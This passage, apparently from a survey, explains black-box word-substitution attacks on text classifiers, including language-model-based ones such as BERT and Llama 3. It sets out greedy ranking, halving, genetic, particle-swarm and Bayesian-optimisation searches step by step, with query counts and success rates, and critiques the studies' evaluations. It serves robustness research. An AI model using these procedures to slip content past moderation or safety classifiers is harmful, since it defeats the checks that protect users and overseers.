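Maheshwary and colleagues also tried replacing words in random order, and their result looks very different from Jin and colleagues' result. Against BERT on IMDB reviews, random order succeeded 90.5% of the time with 508 queries and changed 13.3% of the words, while the full method succeeded 96.4% of the time with 563 queries and changed 7.5%. The most likely explanation for the different results is that Jin and colleagues held the share of changed words fixed and Maheshwary and colleagues did not. The latter also used longer texts and did not check the replacements with a sentence encoder. Without a limit on changes, an attacker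 can make up for a poor ranking by changing more words, so the main benefit of a good ranking is a less altered text.

Li and Yang instead reuse information from earlier attacks. The attacker records every altered text sent to the victim and whether it fooled the victim, then trains a logistic regression on this record to learn which words tend to appear in successful texts. Logistic regression is a simple statistical model that gives each word a weight. The attacker ranks the words of the next text by these weights, without having to delete them one by one.

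Another shortcut reduces the number of replacements to try. Suppose changing "wonderful" to "wondrous" has lowered the score the most so far. The attacker calculates the direction from the vector for "wonderful" to the vector for "wondrous". For the next word, the attacker takes the 100 nearest words but tries only the 30 or so whose direction from that word is closest to the one already calculated.

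Li and Yang report 3 to 30 times fewer queries, but the largest reductions are for a genetic attack. TextFooler's greedy search against BERT needed 1.8 to 2.8 times fewer, with the average falling from 1,134 to 404 queries on IMDB, from 827 to 471 on Yelp and from 357 to 188 on AG News. The attack was still at least as effective, although on AG News it changed 26.6% of the words instead of 22.0%.

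Most of the reduction came from the learned ranking, which on its own lowered the IMDB average by about 700 queries, to 430. Deleting the words one at a time takes only about 215 queries, so the learned ranking must also have reduced the number of replacements the attacker had to try. It only helps an attacker who has many texts to get past the same classifier, because someone with a single review has no record to learn from.

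Hossam and colleagues face a similar trade-off. They build on an earlier attack, Explain2Attack, which trains a separate network to pick out important words and so needs no queries for ranking. They train this network to imitate the victim's outputs. Training on the outputs for 5,000 texts from the victim's test set reduced the average against WordCNN on IMDB from 402.5 to 382.6 queries per review. The attacker must first query the victim on those 5,000 texts, however, and would need to attack about 250 reviews to save as many queries as the training used. Training on the victim's outputs for a different dataset lowered the average against WordCNN to 346 queries but raised the average against WordLSTM from 440 to 653.

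### Finding words by halving the text

Ghosh and Rusert's BinarySelect needs no training or earlier attacks. It is the repeated halving discussed earlier, in which the attacker keeps splitting the half whose removal lowers the score more.

For "A slow start but a truly superb ending", removing the first four words might leave the score at 0.96, while removing the last four lowers it to 0.20. The attacker therefore splits the last four. Removing "a truly" gives 0.91 and removing "superb ending" gives 0.45, so the attacker splits "superb ending" next. Removing "superb" gives 0.55 and removing "ending" gives 0.88, as in the table above. The attacker finds "superb" in six queries instead of eight. A text of n words takes about 2 × log₂(n) queries.

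BinarySelect stores all these scores. If replacing "superb" does not fool the classifier, the attacker moves to the unexplored piece with the lowest score, here "ending" at 0.88, and needs no further queries to select it. In a longer text, the next piece usually contains several words, so the attacker has to split it again.

Halving can fail when words offset one another. If one half contains both "superb" and "dreadful", removing it may barely change the score, and the attacker will look in the other half. Ghosh and Rusert tested BinarySelect on 1,000 AG News items and 1,000 IMDB reviews. Its first ten choices missed the word that mattered most in word-by-word deletion in 255 of the news items and 583 of the reviews, while ten random words missed it in 647 and 921. BinarySelect is better than chance, but it usually misses that word in long texts.

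Whether this tradeoff is acceptable depends on how many words the attacker may change. The table shows Ghosh and Rusert's results for BERT with WordNet replacements, averaged over successful and failed attacks.

| Dataset and limit on changed words | Queries, word by word | Queries, halving | Accuracy left, word by word | Accuracy left, halving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp, at most 15 | 222 | 150 | 47.2% | 52.6% |
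| IMDB, at most 15 | 317 | 173 | 54.4% | 70.0% |
| AG News, at most 15 | 125 | 127 | 62.6% | 64.4% |
| IMDB, no limit | 578 | 746 | 3.8% | 4.8% |

With a limit of 15 words, halving saves many queries on long reviews but fools the classifier less often. It saves none on short news items. Without a limit, halving needs more queries than the ordinary method, because an attacker who has to find many words tests most of the single words as well as the larger pieces.

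Ghosh and Rusert calculated how many fewer queries an attacker would need if it knew in advance how many words it had to change in each review. Against DistilBERT on IMDB, using halving for reviews that needed 30 changes or fewer and word-by-word deletion for the rest would average 341 queries, compared with 407 for deletion alone. Real attackers do not have this information, and the classifier's confidence in its original answer was a poor substitute.

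### Hybrid selection and language-model classifiers

Belde and colleagues (2025) combine the two approaches within each text. Their hybrid method splits the text into two, three or six parts, and keeps splitting the most influential part until it contains no more than 10% of the text. It then tests the remaining words one by one. A sentence-level version starts by finding the most influential sentence. A "dynamic" version chooses the number of parts according to the length of the text. It uses whichever number needed the fewest queries on a separate set of texts, though finding that number also takes queries.

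They tested these methods on six classifiers, including four built on the generative language models GPT-2, GPT-Neo, T5 and Llama 3. The table compares word-by-word ranking on IMDB reviews with the sentence-level method that splits long sentences into three. Query counts are averages over successful attacks only.

| Victim model | Queries, word by word | Queries, sentence-level | Change | Success, word by word | Success, sentence-level |
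|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | 425 | 362 | −15% | 99% | 98% |
| DeBERTa | 303 | 302 | 0% | 70% | 71% |
| GPT-2 | 593 | 443 | −25% | 90% | 98% |
| GPT-Neo | 462 | 445 | −4% | 98% | 98% |
| T5 | 412 | 368 | −11% | 99% | 98% |
| Llama 3 | 430 | 454 | +6% | 98% | 97% |

The paper illustrates its headline reduction in queries of up to 25.82% with a comparison to BinarySelect rather than to the word-by-word method, which needs fewer queries. The best variant differs by victim model. Combining the hybrid and dynamic methods took the fewest queries against Llama 3 but reduced the success rate against GPT-2 from 90% to 69%. On AG News, the same combination needed 151 queries against Llama 3, compared with 155 for the ordinary method.

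Simple WordNet replacements fooled Llama 3, a model from 2024, on almost every IMDB review, about as often as they fooled the much smaller DistilBERT. On AG News they succeeded about two-thirds of the time. A classifier built on a larger language model is therefore not necessarily harder to fool. But the attack had no limit on how many words it could change and no minimum similarity to the original text, so these rates would probably fall under stricter rules.

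Attacks that use fewer queries also tend to change more of the text. Against DistilBERT on IMDB, PWWS used 1,498 queries and changed 5% of the words, while the sentence-level method used 362 and changed 9%. CLARE, another attack that takes its replacements from a masked language model, changed 1% but used 29,460 queries.

### What designers' own tests can show

When researchers test their own attacks, the results are most informative if only one part of the attack changes. Jin and colleagues' test of random order and Ghosh and Rusert's test of halving are examples.

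Comparisons between complete attacks are harder to interpret. Jin and colleagues report that TextFooler succeeded on 99.7% of IMDB reviews against an LSTM and changed 5.1% of the words, while the attack by Alzantot and colleagues succeeded on 97.0% and changed 14.7%. As Maheshwary and colleagues point out, TextFooler filters replacements with a sentence encoder and Alzantot's attack uses a language model, so the difference in results may not come from the search methods.

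A method's average query count also depends on whether failed attacks are included. In Ghosh and Rusert's test on BERT with IMDB reviews and a limit of 15 changes, halving used 45% fewer queries over all attacks but 59% fewer over successful ones. A method that succeeds only on the easiest texts will seem to need few queries if failures are left out. Belde and colleagues' query counts are therefore hard to compare where success rates differ, although the rates are nearly equal for most victims in the table.

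Belde and colleagues acknowledge that they did not ask people to evaluate the replacements. Their 98% success rate against Llama 3 is the share of reviews for which the attack changed the classifier's answer, including any whose meaning also changed.

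## Genetic algorithms and particle swarms

A greedy attack works on a single altered text and keeps every replacement it makes. A population-based attack changes and recombines dozens of altered texts over many rounds. It can keep a replacement that looks useless on its own but may help later, like A and B in the three-word example. But it needs many more queries. The two best-known attacks of this kind use a genetic algorithm and a particle swarm, and both rely on the victim model's scores.

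### The genetic attack, step by step

A genetic algorithm imitates natural selection. Each member of a population has a fitness score, and fitter members are more likely to become parents. Their children combine features of both parents and undergo small random changes. In the attack by Alzantot and colleagues, the members are altered texts. A text's fitness is the probability the victim model assigns to the label the attacker wants.

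The attack relies on a procedure called Perturb, which changes one word:

1. The attacker picks a word at random, skipping articles and prepositions. A word with twice as many close neighbours in the vector space is twice as likely to come up.
2. The attacker takes the word's eight nearest neighbours in the counter-fitted vector space and discards any that are too far away.
3. A language model scores how well each remaining neighbour fits the surrounding words, and the attacker keeps the top four.
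4. The attacker queries the victim model with each of the four in place and keeps the one that gives the highest fitness.

The full attack repeats this procedure many times:

1. The attacker runs Perturb 60 times on the original text to create the first generation.
2. If the fittest text already receives the wrong label, the attack stops.
3. Otherwise, the fittest text passes unchanged into the next generation.
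4. To fill each of the other 59 places, the attacker draws two parents with probability proportional to their fitness. The child takes each of its words at random from one parent or the other, which is called crossover. The attacker then runs Perturb on the child, which serves as the mutation.
5. The attacker returns to step 2, and gives up after 20 rounds.

Only the last step of Perturb queries the victim model. It takes up to four queries per text, so a generation of 60 texts takes up to 240, and an attack that runs for all 20 rounds can take nearly 5,000.

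### Crossover in the three-word example

In the three-word example, changing both A and B fools the classifier, but changing only one of them makes it more confident in the correct label. A search that changes one word at a time and keeps only improvements therefore never reaches the text with both changes. A genetic algorithm can reach it by combining a parent that has only A changed with one that has only B changed. The child takes each word from either parent with equal probability, so it has both changes with probability 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4.

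The attacker also has to pair the right parents. Suppose each single change appears in a third of the population, and the fitness scores are 0.07 for A, 0.08 for B and 0.20 for C. The attacker then pairs A with B only about 9% of the time, and about one child in 44 gets both changes through crossover. In a round of 59 children, the chance of at least one such child is about 74%. Mutation can also produce one, since Perturb may change B in a child that already has A changed.

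All of this assumes that texts with only A or only B changed can enter the population. They can under the steps above, because Perturb inserts the best of the four candidates even if it lowers the fitness. But Alzantot and colleagues also describe Perturb as choosing a word that increases the target label's score. If the attacker enforced that rule, neither text would enter the population, and the genetic attack would get stuck at C just as greedy search does.

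Yoo and colleagues point out that crossover can produce a child that breaks the constraints even when both parents satisfy them. The original program did not check for this, but their version checks each child and repeats the crossover up to 20 times if the child fails.

### What the genetic attack achieved

The 97% success rate and 14.7% modification rate mentioned earlier for IMDB come from Alzantot and colleagues' attack on an LSTM with 90% accuracy. They tested the attack on 1,000 correctly classified reviews of at most 100 words. On SNLI, the attacker had to turn "entailment" into "contradiction" or the reverse. The attack succeeded on 70% of 500 sentence pairs and changed 23% of the words, or about two words in a nine-word sentence. The SNLI classifier was a simple network that adds up the word vectors of each sentence.

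Replacing one word could be enough to change the classifier's label. In one SNLI pair, the first sentence describes a runner striving for the finish line, and the second reads "A runner wants to head for the finish line." The classifier was 86% confident that the second follows from the first. When "racer" replaced "runner", it labelled the pair a contradiction, with 43% confidence.

To test whether the population helped, Alzantot and colleagues also applied Perturb greedily to a single text. This succeeded on only 52% of the IMDB reviews and changed 19% of the words. The full attack is much stronger, but it also sends far more queries, so the comparison doesn't establish that the population is the reason. A greedy attack that restarted many times from the original text might have closed some of the gap.

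Twenty volunteers then read 100 of the altered reviews, and 92.3% of their answers matched the original label. Alzantot and colleagues report no answers for unaltered reviews, so it is unclear how many mismatches came from the attack rather than ordinary disagreement. The volunteers also compared each altered review with its original on a scale from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very different). The average was 2.23, only slightly on the similar side of the 2.5 midpoint, though Alzantot and colleagues call the difference small.

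### A faster version with fixed candidate sets

In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) trained classifiers to resist word replacements and needed an attack to test them. They found two problems with the original genetic attack. It looks up neighbours and language-model scores for the current text, so one replacement can allow or rule out others, and the slow language model has to run again in every round. It can also replace the same word repeatedly, letting the meaning drift further each time.

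The drift could be large, because a chain of small, individually acceptable steps can connect words with opposite meanings. Jia and colleagues linked every word in a 50,000-word vocabulary to its permitted neighbours, then to their neighbours, and so on. One connected group contained 19,122 words, including "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible".

In their version, each word's candidate set depends only on the original text, and the attacker may change each word only once. The attack uses a faster language model with six words of context on either side instead of one, and rejects any replacement that makes the passage more than about 150 times less probable. The population is still 60, but the search runs for 40 rounds.

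This attack reduced the accuracy of a normally trained convolutional network on IMDB reviews from 89% to 7.9%. On SNLI, the accuracy of a network that adds up word vectors fell from 83% to 40.5%. *Towards Robustness Against Natural Language Word Substitutions* (2021) reports that a genetic attack also reduced the accuracy of a normally trained BERT, a newer model, to 16.4% on IMDB.

Jia and colleagues also provide a rare measure of how many successful texts a search misses. For some reviews, they proved that no permitted combination of replacements would change the label. The median review has 10^31 combinations, far too many to try, so the proof instead calculates the range of values that each part of the network could take. For a convolutional network trained to resist the attack, the proof covered 742 of 1,000 reviews. The genetic attack succeeded on about 60 reviews and left 750 correctly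 classified, so a perfect search would have succeeded on at most eight more.

The genetic search did well, but the test was easy. Against this network, the attack either succeeded after changing a couple of words or failed, so it seldom had to find a long combination of changes. For the normally trained network, the proof covered only 0.1% of reviews, so it is unknown how many of the 7.9% that survived the attack could have been broken by a better search.

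Fixed candidate sets did not guarantee sensible texts. In one favourable review, the opening "Jim Carrey shines in this beautiful movie" became "Jim Carrey stars in this handsome movie", and a later passage, "I saw this in theaters so many times", became "I watched this in theatres too many time". The convolutional network labelled the altered review negative. A reader would probably still see that the reviewer liked the film, but would also notice something wrong with the text.

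### Letting the search revise its choices

Wang, Jin and He (2019), in *Natural Language Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Word Level*, argue that a search tends to get stuck if it can change each word only once. Their attack can therefore change a word again or restore the original, up to a fixed number of times per word.

They attribute to Alzantot and colleagues the rule that each word can be changed only once, but Jia and colleagues criticise the same attack for allowing repeated changes. The published algorithm does allow them, as Jia and colleagues say. Morris and colleagues' version in TextAttack has the once-only rule, so results reported for "the genetic attack" can come from different algorithms.

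Wang and colleagues also changed the first generation and the crossover. Their first generation contains one text for each word of the original, with that word replaced by its most effective synonym. For crossover, they cut both parents at the same random point and join the start of one to the end of the other.

Single-cut crossover is less likely than word-by-word crossover to combine neighbouring changes from two parents, but more likely to preserve them once one parent has both. Suppose one parent has one word of a 100-word review changed, and the other parent has the next word changed. Only a cut exactly between the two words can combine the changes, so a child gets both about once in 200 times, compared with once in four for word-by-word crossover. Once a single parent has both changes, the child inherits the pair about half the time with a single cut, compared with a quarter of the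 time with word-by-word crossover.

The table shows the accuracy that remained after each attack, in tests on 200 texts per dataset and victim model.

| Victim model and dataset | Before attack | Original genetic attack | Wang and colleagues' attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| WordCNN, IMDB | 88.7% | 7.1% | 0.9% |
| LSTM, IMDB | 87.3% | 2.6% | 0.9% |
| WordCNN, AG News | 91.7% | 24.1% | 21.5% |
| LSTM, AG News | 91.8% | 43.8% | 40.0% |
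| WordCNN, Yahoo Answers | 68.4% | 13.7% | 8.9% |
| LSTM, Yahoo Answers | 71.6% | 15.8% | 10.5% |

The newer attack also usually changed fewer words. The modification rate fell from 10.0% to 5.3% against the LSTM on IMDB, but rose from 10.3% to 12.1% against WordCNN on AG News. Wang and colleagues do not report the number of queries. The initial population has one text per word, so a 200-word review starts with 200 texts instead of 60. Part of the attack's advantage may therefore come from making more queries rather than from a better search.

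Some of its replacements also change the sentiment. In one film review, the attack changed "a warm and enjoyable experience" to "a lukewarm and agreeable experience", and the LSTM then labelled the review negative. "Lukewarm" is close to "warm" in the vector space, but in a film review it is a criticism. The rest of the review is still favourable, so the correct label is probably still positive, but it is reasonable for the word to affect the classifier's output.

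### Searching for several qualities at once

Fitness in the attacks above depends only on the classifier's score, and constraints take care of the quality of the text. Mathai, Khare and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Black-Box Attacks On Text Classifiers Using Multi-Objective Genetic Optimization*, make quality part of the fitness instead. Each altered text gets three scores:

- how far the classifier's probabilities have moved from those for the original;
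- how many words match the original in the same position, divided by the number of distinct word-and-position pairs in the two texts together (if two words out of four match, this is 2/6);
- how similar the two texts are according to a sentence encoder.

The search compares the three scores separately instead of adding them together. It ranks one text above another if the first is at least as good on all three. For example, a text with scores of 0.50, 0.80 and 0.95 ranks above one with 0.40, 0.80 and 0.90. Neither ranks above a text with 0.70, 0.60 and 0.85, which shifts the classifier's output more but is less similar to the original. When neither of two texts ranks above the other, the search favours the one that is less like the rest of the population, to keep a range of trade-offs between the scores.

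The search runs for up to 60 rounds. The attacker then picks the text that best combines similarity to the original and fluency, using a separate language model to measure fluency.

Mutations come from neighbouring word vectors or from a network trained to reproduce its input sentence. The network's top output is usually the sentence itself, but the next few tend to differ by a word or two, and the attacker uses those. Mathai and colleagues trained the network partly on the test texts they later attacked, which an outside attacker might not have in advance.

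The attack's reported success rates averaged 65.67% on SST and 36.45% on IMDB when it combined word replacements with typing errors. These averages cover three LSTM classifiers, which read characters, words or both. DeepWordBug, the spelling attack described earlier, averaged 43.93% and 18.1%. With word replacements alone, the new attack's averages fell to about 50% and 27%, and it was less successful than DeepWordBug against the word-level classifier on SST (47.4% compared with 52.2%).

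This attack did worse on long texts, where other attacks usually do better. A likely reason is that two of its three scores reward texts that have barely changed, so the search keeps many texts that do not fool the classifier. On SST it replaced about two words per text, while DeepWordBug altered about six.

Mathai and colleagues asked 34 students and researchers to judge pairs of original and altered texts. The participants gave both texts the same label in 94% of cases and, when asked directly, judged 85% of the pairs to have the same meaning. A reader can see that "burdensome" has replaced "cumbersome" and still call both reviews negative. The matching labels therefore do not show that users were unable to distinguish the altered text from the original, although the paper's summary presents them that way. Seeing the texts side by side may also have encouraged participants to label them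 alike.

### How a swarm searches through texts

Particle swarm optimisation is inspired by flocks of birds. Particles move through a space, each with a position and a velocity. Each particle steers towards the best position it has visited so far (its individual best) and the best position any particle has visited (the global best).

The original particle swarm optimization method needs a continuous space. Zang and colleagues adapted it to text by treating each altered text as a particle's position, with one coordinate per word. The particle's velocity is a list of numbers, one for each word. If a word's number is v, the word has a probability of 1/(1 + e^−v) of changing when the particle moves. This probability is 50% for v = 0 and 73% for v = 1.

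The attack runs as follows:

1. The attacker makes 60 copies of the original text and replaces one random word in each. The velocities start at random values between −1 and 1.
2. The attacker queries the victim model with each text and updates the individual and global bests. If any text gets the wrong label, the attack stops.
3. The attacker updates the velocities.
4. Each particle may move towards its individual best, copying words from it with the probabilities that its velocity gives. It may then do the same with the global best.
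5. Each particle may mutate, which replaces one random word. The attacker then returns to step 2, for up to 20 rounds.

Over the attack, a particle's chance of moving towards its individual best falls from 0.8 to 0.2, and its chance of moving towards the global best rises from 0.2 to 0.8. The particles therefore explore separately at first and gather around the best text later. The probability of mutation is max(0, 1 − 2m), where m is the share of words already changed. A 20-word text with three changed words mutates 70% of the time, and one with ten changed words never mutates.

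For each word, the velocity update is:

v ← ωv + (1 − ω) × [I(p, x) + I(g, x)]

Here x is the particle's current word, and p and g are the words in the same position in the individual and global bests. The weight ω falls from 0.8 to 0.2 over the rounds. Zang and colleagues define I as 1 if the two words are the same and −1 if they differ.

The signs appear to be reversed. If v is 0, ω is 0.8 and the particle's word differs from the word in both best texts, the new velocity is −0.4 and the chance of copying the better word falls to 40%. If the word already matches, the chance rises to 60%, but copying it changes nothing. Swapping the signs would produce the pull towards the best texts that Zang and colleagues describe.

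Unlike a genetic algorithm, a swarm can't directly combine changes from two ordinary members. In the three-word example, the global best after the first round is the text with C changed. A particle with only A changed can copy C from the global best, but it can't copy B from another particle, so A and B are first combined through mutation. The particle mutates with probability 1 − 2/3 = 1/3, and a third of those mutations pick B, so the chance of adding B is about one in nine per round. With 60 particles, the combination is likely to appear quickly.

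### What the swarm attack achieved

Zang and colleagues compared three search methods on texts of 10 to 100 words and counted an attack as a failure if it changed more than 25% of the words. The greedy method comes from PWWS. The first three columns of results use synonyms from WordNet, and the last uses the much larger candidate sets from HowNet.

| Victim model and dataset | Greedy, WordNet | Genetic, WordNet | Swarm, WordNet | Swarm, HowNet |
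|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, IMDB | 87.2% | 95.5% | 98.7% | 100.0% |
| LSTM, SST-2 | 73.3% | 73.0% | 79.2% | 93.8% |
| LSTM, SNLI | 57.7% | 51.4% | 61.8% | 73.4% |
| BERT, IMDB | 73.0% | 92.9% | 96.2% | 98.7% |
| BERT, SST-2 | 64.6% | 78.4% | 80.9% | 91.2% |
| BERT, SNLI | 52.7% | 56.0% | 62.6% | 78.9% |

With the same candidate replacements, the swarm beat the genetic algorithm by 2.5 to 10.4 percentage points. On the two datasets with short texts, switching the swarm from WordNet to HowNet added 10.3 to 16.3 points. Much of the complete attack's advantage on those datasets comes from having more replacements to choose from. The genetic algorithm did not always beat greedy search, and did clearly worse against the LSTM on SNLI.

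More replacements help only if the altered texts keep their labels. Zang and colleagues showed readers 200 SST-2 sentences altered by the swarm attack on BERT. The readers gave 72.0% of them their original label, compared with 90.0% of unaltered sentences. If 72.0% of all the successful attacks keep their original label, the success rate falls from 91.2% to about 66%.

They also loosened the constraints on the original genetic attack. Against BERT on SST-2, its success rate rose from 66.2% to 83.5%, while validity fell from 74.5% to 56.5%. Multiplying the two gives about 49% before and 47% after, so the higher success rate brought no increase in valid successes. Against the LSTM, the same calculation gives an increase from 44% to 54%, much less than the rise in the reported success rate, from 67.7% to 90.3%.

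*Chain Association-based Attacking and Shielding Natural Language Processing Systems* (2024) also uses a particle swarm, but its candidates are words that a person can connect to the original through one or more associations. These chains of associations can branch and run through several layers, which creates a huge search space. The attack looks for short chains because readers have to trace them back to the intended word.

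### Why these attacks need thousands of queries

With the standard population of 60 texts and limit of 20 rounds, even one query per text per round comes to 1,200 queries. The genetic attack makes this many queries times the number of candidates it tries for each word.

The number of queries the swarm needs depends on how it mutates the text. Replacing a random word, as Zang and colleagues describe, takes only the one query that scores the new text. The much higher query count given earlier applies to Yoo and colleagues' version, which tries every substitute at every position before it samples one of the results.

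Yoo and colleagues measured the queries that successful attacks on BERT needed. The ranges cover three sources of replacements, each with its own constraints.

| Dataset | Genetic algorithm | Particle swarm |
|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 5,098 to 11,015 | 20,279 to 62,346 |
| MR | 516 to 1,670 | 2,039 to 2,413 |
| SNLI | 78 to 477 | 398 to 1,248 |

The genetic algorithm needed several times as many queries on long Yelp reviews as on short MR reviews, although its maximum number of queries does not depend on text length. Each round adds at most one new change to a text, apart from changes it gets through crossover. A long review usually needs more changes, so the attack runs for more rounds before it succeeds.

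Genetic algorithms and particle swarms both did worse than greedy search on Yelp and MR when Yoo and colleagues gave every method the same small query budget. Both are also slow. Jia and colleagues' faster version of the genetic algorithm still took more than three hours to attack 1,000 IMDB reviews.

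## Bayesian optimisation

Genetic algorithms and particle swarms need so many queries partly because they make limited use of the scores they collect. A swarm attack, for example, is guided only by its best texts. Bayesian optimisation uses past scores, good and bad, to predict how the victim model would score untried texts, then queries the text that looks most promising.

In 2022, Lee and colleagues introduced the Blockwise Bayesian Attack, a score-based attack that uses Bayesian optimisation. Like a genetic algorithm, it can choose any combination of the allowed replacements, but in most of their tests it needed only a few hundred queries per text.

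### Predicting scores from past queries

A Gaussian process uses the scores of texts already tried to predict the score of any untried text. The prediction is fairly reliable for texts similar to those already tried, but little more than a guess for very different ones. The Gaussian process also gives a variance, which measures how uncertain each prediction is.

The score L is negative while the classifier is right and reaches zero when the attack succeeds. Lee and colleagues compute it from logits, the raw scores a classifier produces before converting them to percentages, so L can fall below −1. In a task with two categories, an L of −2 means the classifier is 88% confident in the correct label. An attacker who sees only percentages can recover L by dividing the percentage for the most likely wrong category by the percentage for the correct one and taking the logarithm, unless the service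 rounds the percentages heavily.

Suppose the attacker has already tried several texts. Let y be the list of their scores, K the table of similarities between every pair of them, and k the list of their similarities to an untried text. If the attacker expects an average score of m and a variance of v before seeing any results, the prediction for the untried text is:

mean = m + kᵀK⁻¹(y − m)

variance = v − kᵀK⁻¹k

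The first formula moves the prediction from m towards the scores of similar texts. The inverse of the table, K⁻¹, keeps near-duplicates from counting twice. The second formula lowers the uncertainty when the attacker has already tried a similar text. Lee and colleagues add a small noise term to K.

The attacker then has to decide which text to query. Always picking the highest prediction would keep the search close to texts it already knows, while always picking the highest variance would waste queries on poor texts. Lee and colleagues use expected improvement, the average amount by which the new score would beat the best score so far, counting any shortfall as zero. For a prediction with mean μ and standard deviation σ (the square root of the variance), this is:

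expected improvement = (μ − best) × Φ(z) + σ × φ(z), where z = (μ − best)/σ

φ is the height of the standard bell curve at z, and Φ is the area under the curve to the left of z. A text can have a high expected improvement because its predicted score is high or because the prediction is very uncertain.

### How the attack measures similarity

The predictions depend on the kernel, the formula for the similarity of two texts. Lee and colleagues give each word position i its own length-scale, βᵢ. The similarity starts at v and is multiplied by exp(−1/βᵢ) for each position where the two texts have different words. Changing a word hardly affects the score if its position has a long length-scale, but may affect it a lot if the length-scale is short.

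Suppose the attacker has scored one text at −2, and that m is 0, v is 1 and there is no noise. The attacker can change a word with a length-scale of 5 or one with a length-scale of 0.5.

| | Length-scale 5 | Length-scale 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the text already scored | 0.82 | 0.14 |
| Predicted score | −1.64 | −0.27 |
| Variance | 0.33 | 0.98 |
| Expected improvement | 0.45 | 1.75 |

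For the first word, the similarity is exp(−1/5), or 0.82. The predicted score is 0.82 × (−2) = −1.64, and the variance is 1 − 0.82² = 0.33. The predicted score is 0.36 better than the best score, and the standard deviation is 0.57, so the expected improvement is 0.36 × 0.74 + 0.57 × 0.33 = 0.45. The second word has a much higher expected improvement, so the attacker tries that one.

Much of the gap comes from assuming that an average text scores 0, which makes almost any text look better than the one already scored. Lee and colleagues instead estimate m from the data. If m were −2, both predictions would be −2, and the expected improvements would be 0.23 and 0.40. The attacker would still choose the second word, but only because its effect is less certain.

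The attacker does not know the length-scales in advance, so the attack starts by assuming that 1/βᵢ averages 0.5, a value at which one changed word gives a similarity of 0.61. It then adjusts the length-scales to fit the scores it receives. If texts that differ at a position have very different scores, that position gets a shorter length-scale. The length-scales therefore provide a kind of word importance ranking that improves during the attack, whereas TextFooler and PWWS rank the words only once, at the start.

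The kernel depends only on whether two words differ. It treats "splendid" and "dreadful" as equally different from "superb", so trying one substitute for a word gives information about that position, but none that depends on what the next substitute means. The attack therefore requires no linguistic information. Lee and colleagues ran it on a classifier that separates enzymes from other proteins, replacing amino acids instead of words. It succeeded on 99.8% of the proteins, compared with 83.8% for TextFooler.

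### Working through a long text in blocks

Bayesian optimisation works poorly when many parts of a text can change at once, because the number of queries it needs grows exponentially with the number of parts. Fitting the Gaussian process also becomes slow as the number of texts grows, because the time needed to invert the covariance matrix K grows with the cube of that number. Ten times as many texts take about 1,000 times as long.

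To limit both problems, the attack divides a text into blocks of 40 words and searches one block at a time:

1. The attacker deletes each block in turn and records how much L changes. The block with the largest change comes first.
2. The attacker queries a few random combinations of the words allowed in that block.
3. The attacker fits the Gaussian process and uses it to choose the next few texts to query.
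4. The attacker repeats step 3 until a text fools the classifier or the block's query budget runs out. The budget equals the total number of substitutes for the words in the block.
5. The attacker keeps the best text found so far and moves to the next block. After the last one, the attacker adds up 1/βᵢ over the words in each block, puts the blocks with the highest totals first, and starts another pass.

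A 240-word review has six blocks, so ranking them takes six queries, whereas TextFooler needs 240 to rank the words. Most AG News items and MR reviews fit in a single block, so dividing texts into blocks makes little difference when they are short.

The query budget roughly equals the number of queries a greedy attack would need to try each substitute once. The Bayesian attack can use those queries on any combination in the block, and it can make further passes if the first one fails.

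The attacker also limits how many past texts go into each fit. It uses only texts from earlier work on the same block, because a block's words stay fixed while other blocks change, so scores from that work give no information about how the block's words affect L. If there are more of these texts than the block's budget, the attacker picks one at random, then repeatedly adds the text that differs most from its closest match among those already picked. This keeps the sample varied by leaving out near-duplicates.

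With 20 words and ten substitutes each, the budget is 200 queries. A later pass can start with up to 200 old texts and add 200 new ones, so the Gaussian process handles at most about 400 texts at this stage, no matter how long the attack runs.

### Choosing the next texts to query

Even a single block has far too many combinations for the attacker to calculate the expected improvement of each, so the attack considers only texts that differ by one word from the best text so far. It can replace an original word, restore one, or exchange one substitute for another, which allows it to correct earlier choices.

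On its own, this local search can still get stuck, as it would at C in the three-word example. The random texts at the start of each block can help it escape. Of the example's eight combinations, counting the original, two fool the classifier, so two random draws have a 44% chance of finding at least one.

The attack sends queries in batches of four, which the victim model can process in parallel. The four texts with the highest expected improvement might all change the same word and provide much the same information, so Lee and colleagues choose each batch using a determinantal point process, a probability model that favours varied sets. The attacker takes the 100 texts with the highest expected improvement and puts the top one in the batch. From the rest, the attacker repeatedly adds the text that most increases the determinant of the batch's covariance matrix, until the batch has four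 texts.

For two texts, the determinant is the product of their variances minus the square of their covariance, which measures how closely the two predictions are linked. Suppose the attacker has scored only the original text, and two of its words both have a length-scale of 5. With v = 1 and no noise, two texts that replace the same word with different substitutes give a determinant of about 0.09, while two texts that each replace a different word give about 0.11, so the attacker would choose the second pair.

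### Undoing unnecessary changes

The random combinations in step 2 may change most of the words in a block. If every word in a 40-word block had ten substitutes, a random combination would change about 36 words. The resulting text may well fool the classifier, but it would look very different from the original.

Once the attack succeeds, a second stage called post-optimisation looks for a successful text with fewer changes. It considers texts that differ from the current one in at most two words and are closer to the original. For example, it might restore one original word and change the substitute used for another. The attacker again uses the Gaussian process to choose which text to query. Whenever one of these texts fools the classifier, it becomes the new starting point. The stage ends after a fixed number of queries without success.

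Lee and colleagues set this number between 20 and 200, depending on the dataset, the victim model and the attack they were comparing with. A higher number generally leads to fewer changed words but more queries. Choosing it separately for each comparison may have helped their attack do better on both measures.

### Results against BERT

Lee and colleagues tested the attack on 500 texts per dataset. In each comparison, both attacks chose from the same candidate sets. The table shows results against BERT. "Hashing attack" is Maheshwary and colleagues' method, which groups similar texts to use fewer queries. The averages include failed attacks.

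| Dataset | Candidates | Other attack | Success, other | Success, Bayesian | Queries, other | Queries, Bayesian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | WordNet | PWWS | 57.1% | 77.4% | 367 | 217 |
| AG News | Word vectors | TextFooler | 84.7% | 96.0% | 346 | 154 |
| AG News | HowNet | Particle swarm | 67.2% | 70.8% | 65,860 | 5,176 |
| IMDB | WordNet | PWWS | 97.6% | 99.6% | 1,672 | 449 |
| IMDB | Word vectors | TextFooler | 99.1% | 99.6% | 712 | 339 |
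| IMDB | HowNet | Particle swarm | 100.0% | 100.0% | 113,343 | 352 |
| Yelp | WordNet | Hashing attack | 92.6% | 98.8% | 389 | 271 |

The Bayesian attack also changed fewer words in all of these comparisons. The largest difference was on AG News, where it changed 18.9% of the words and TextFooler changed 24.9%.

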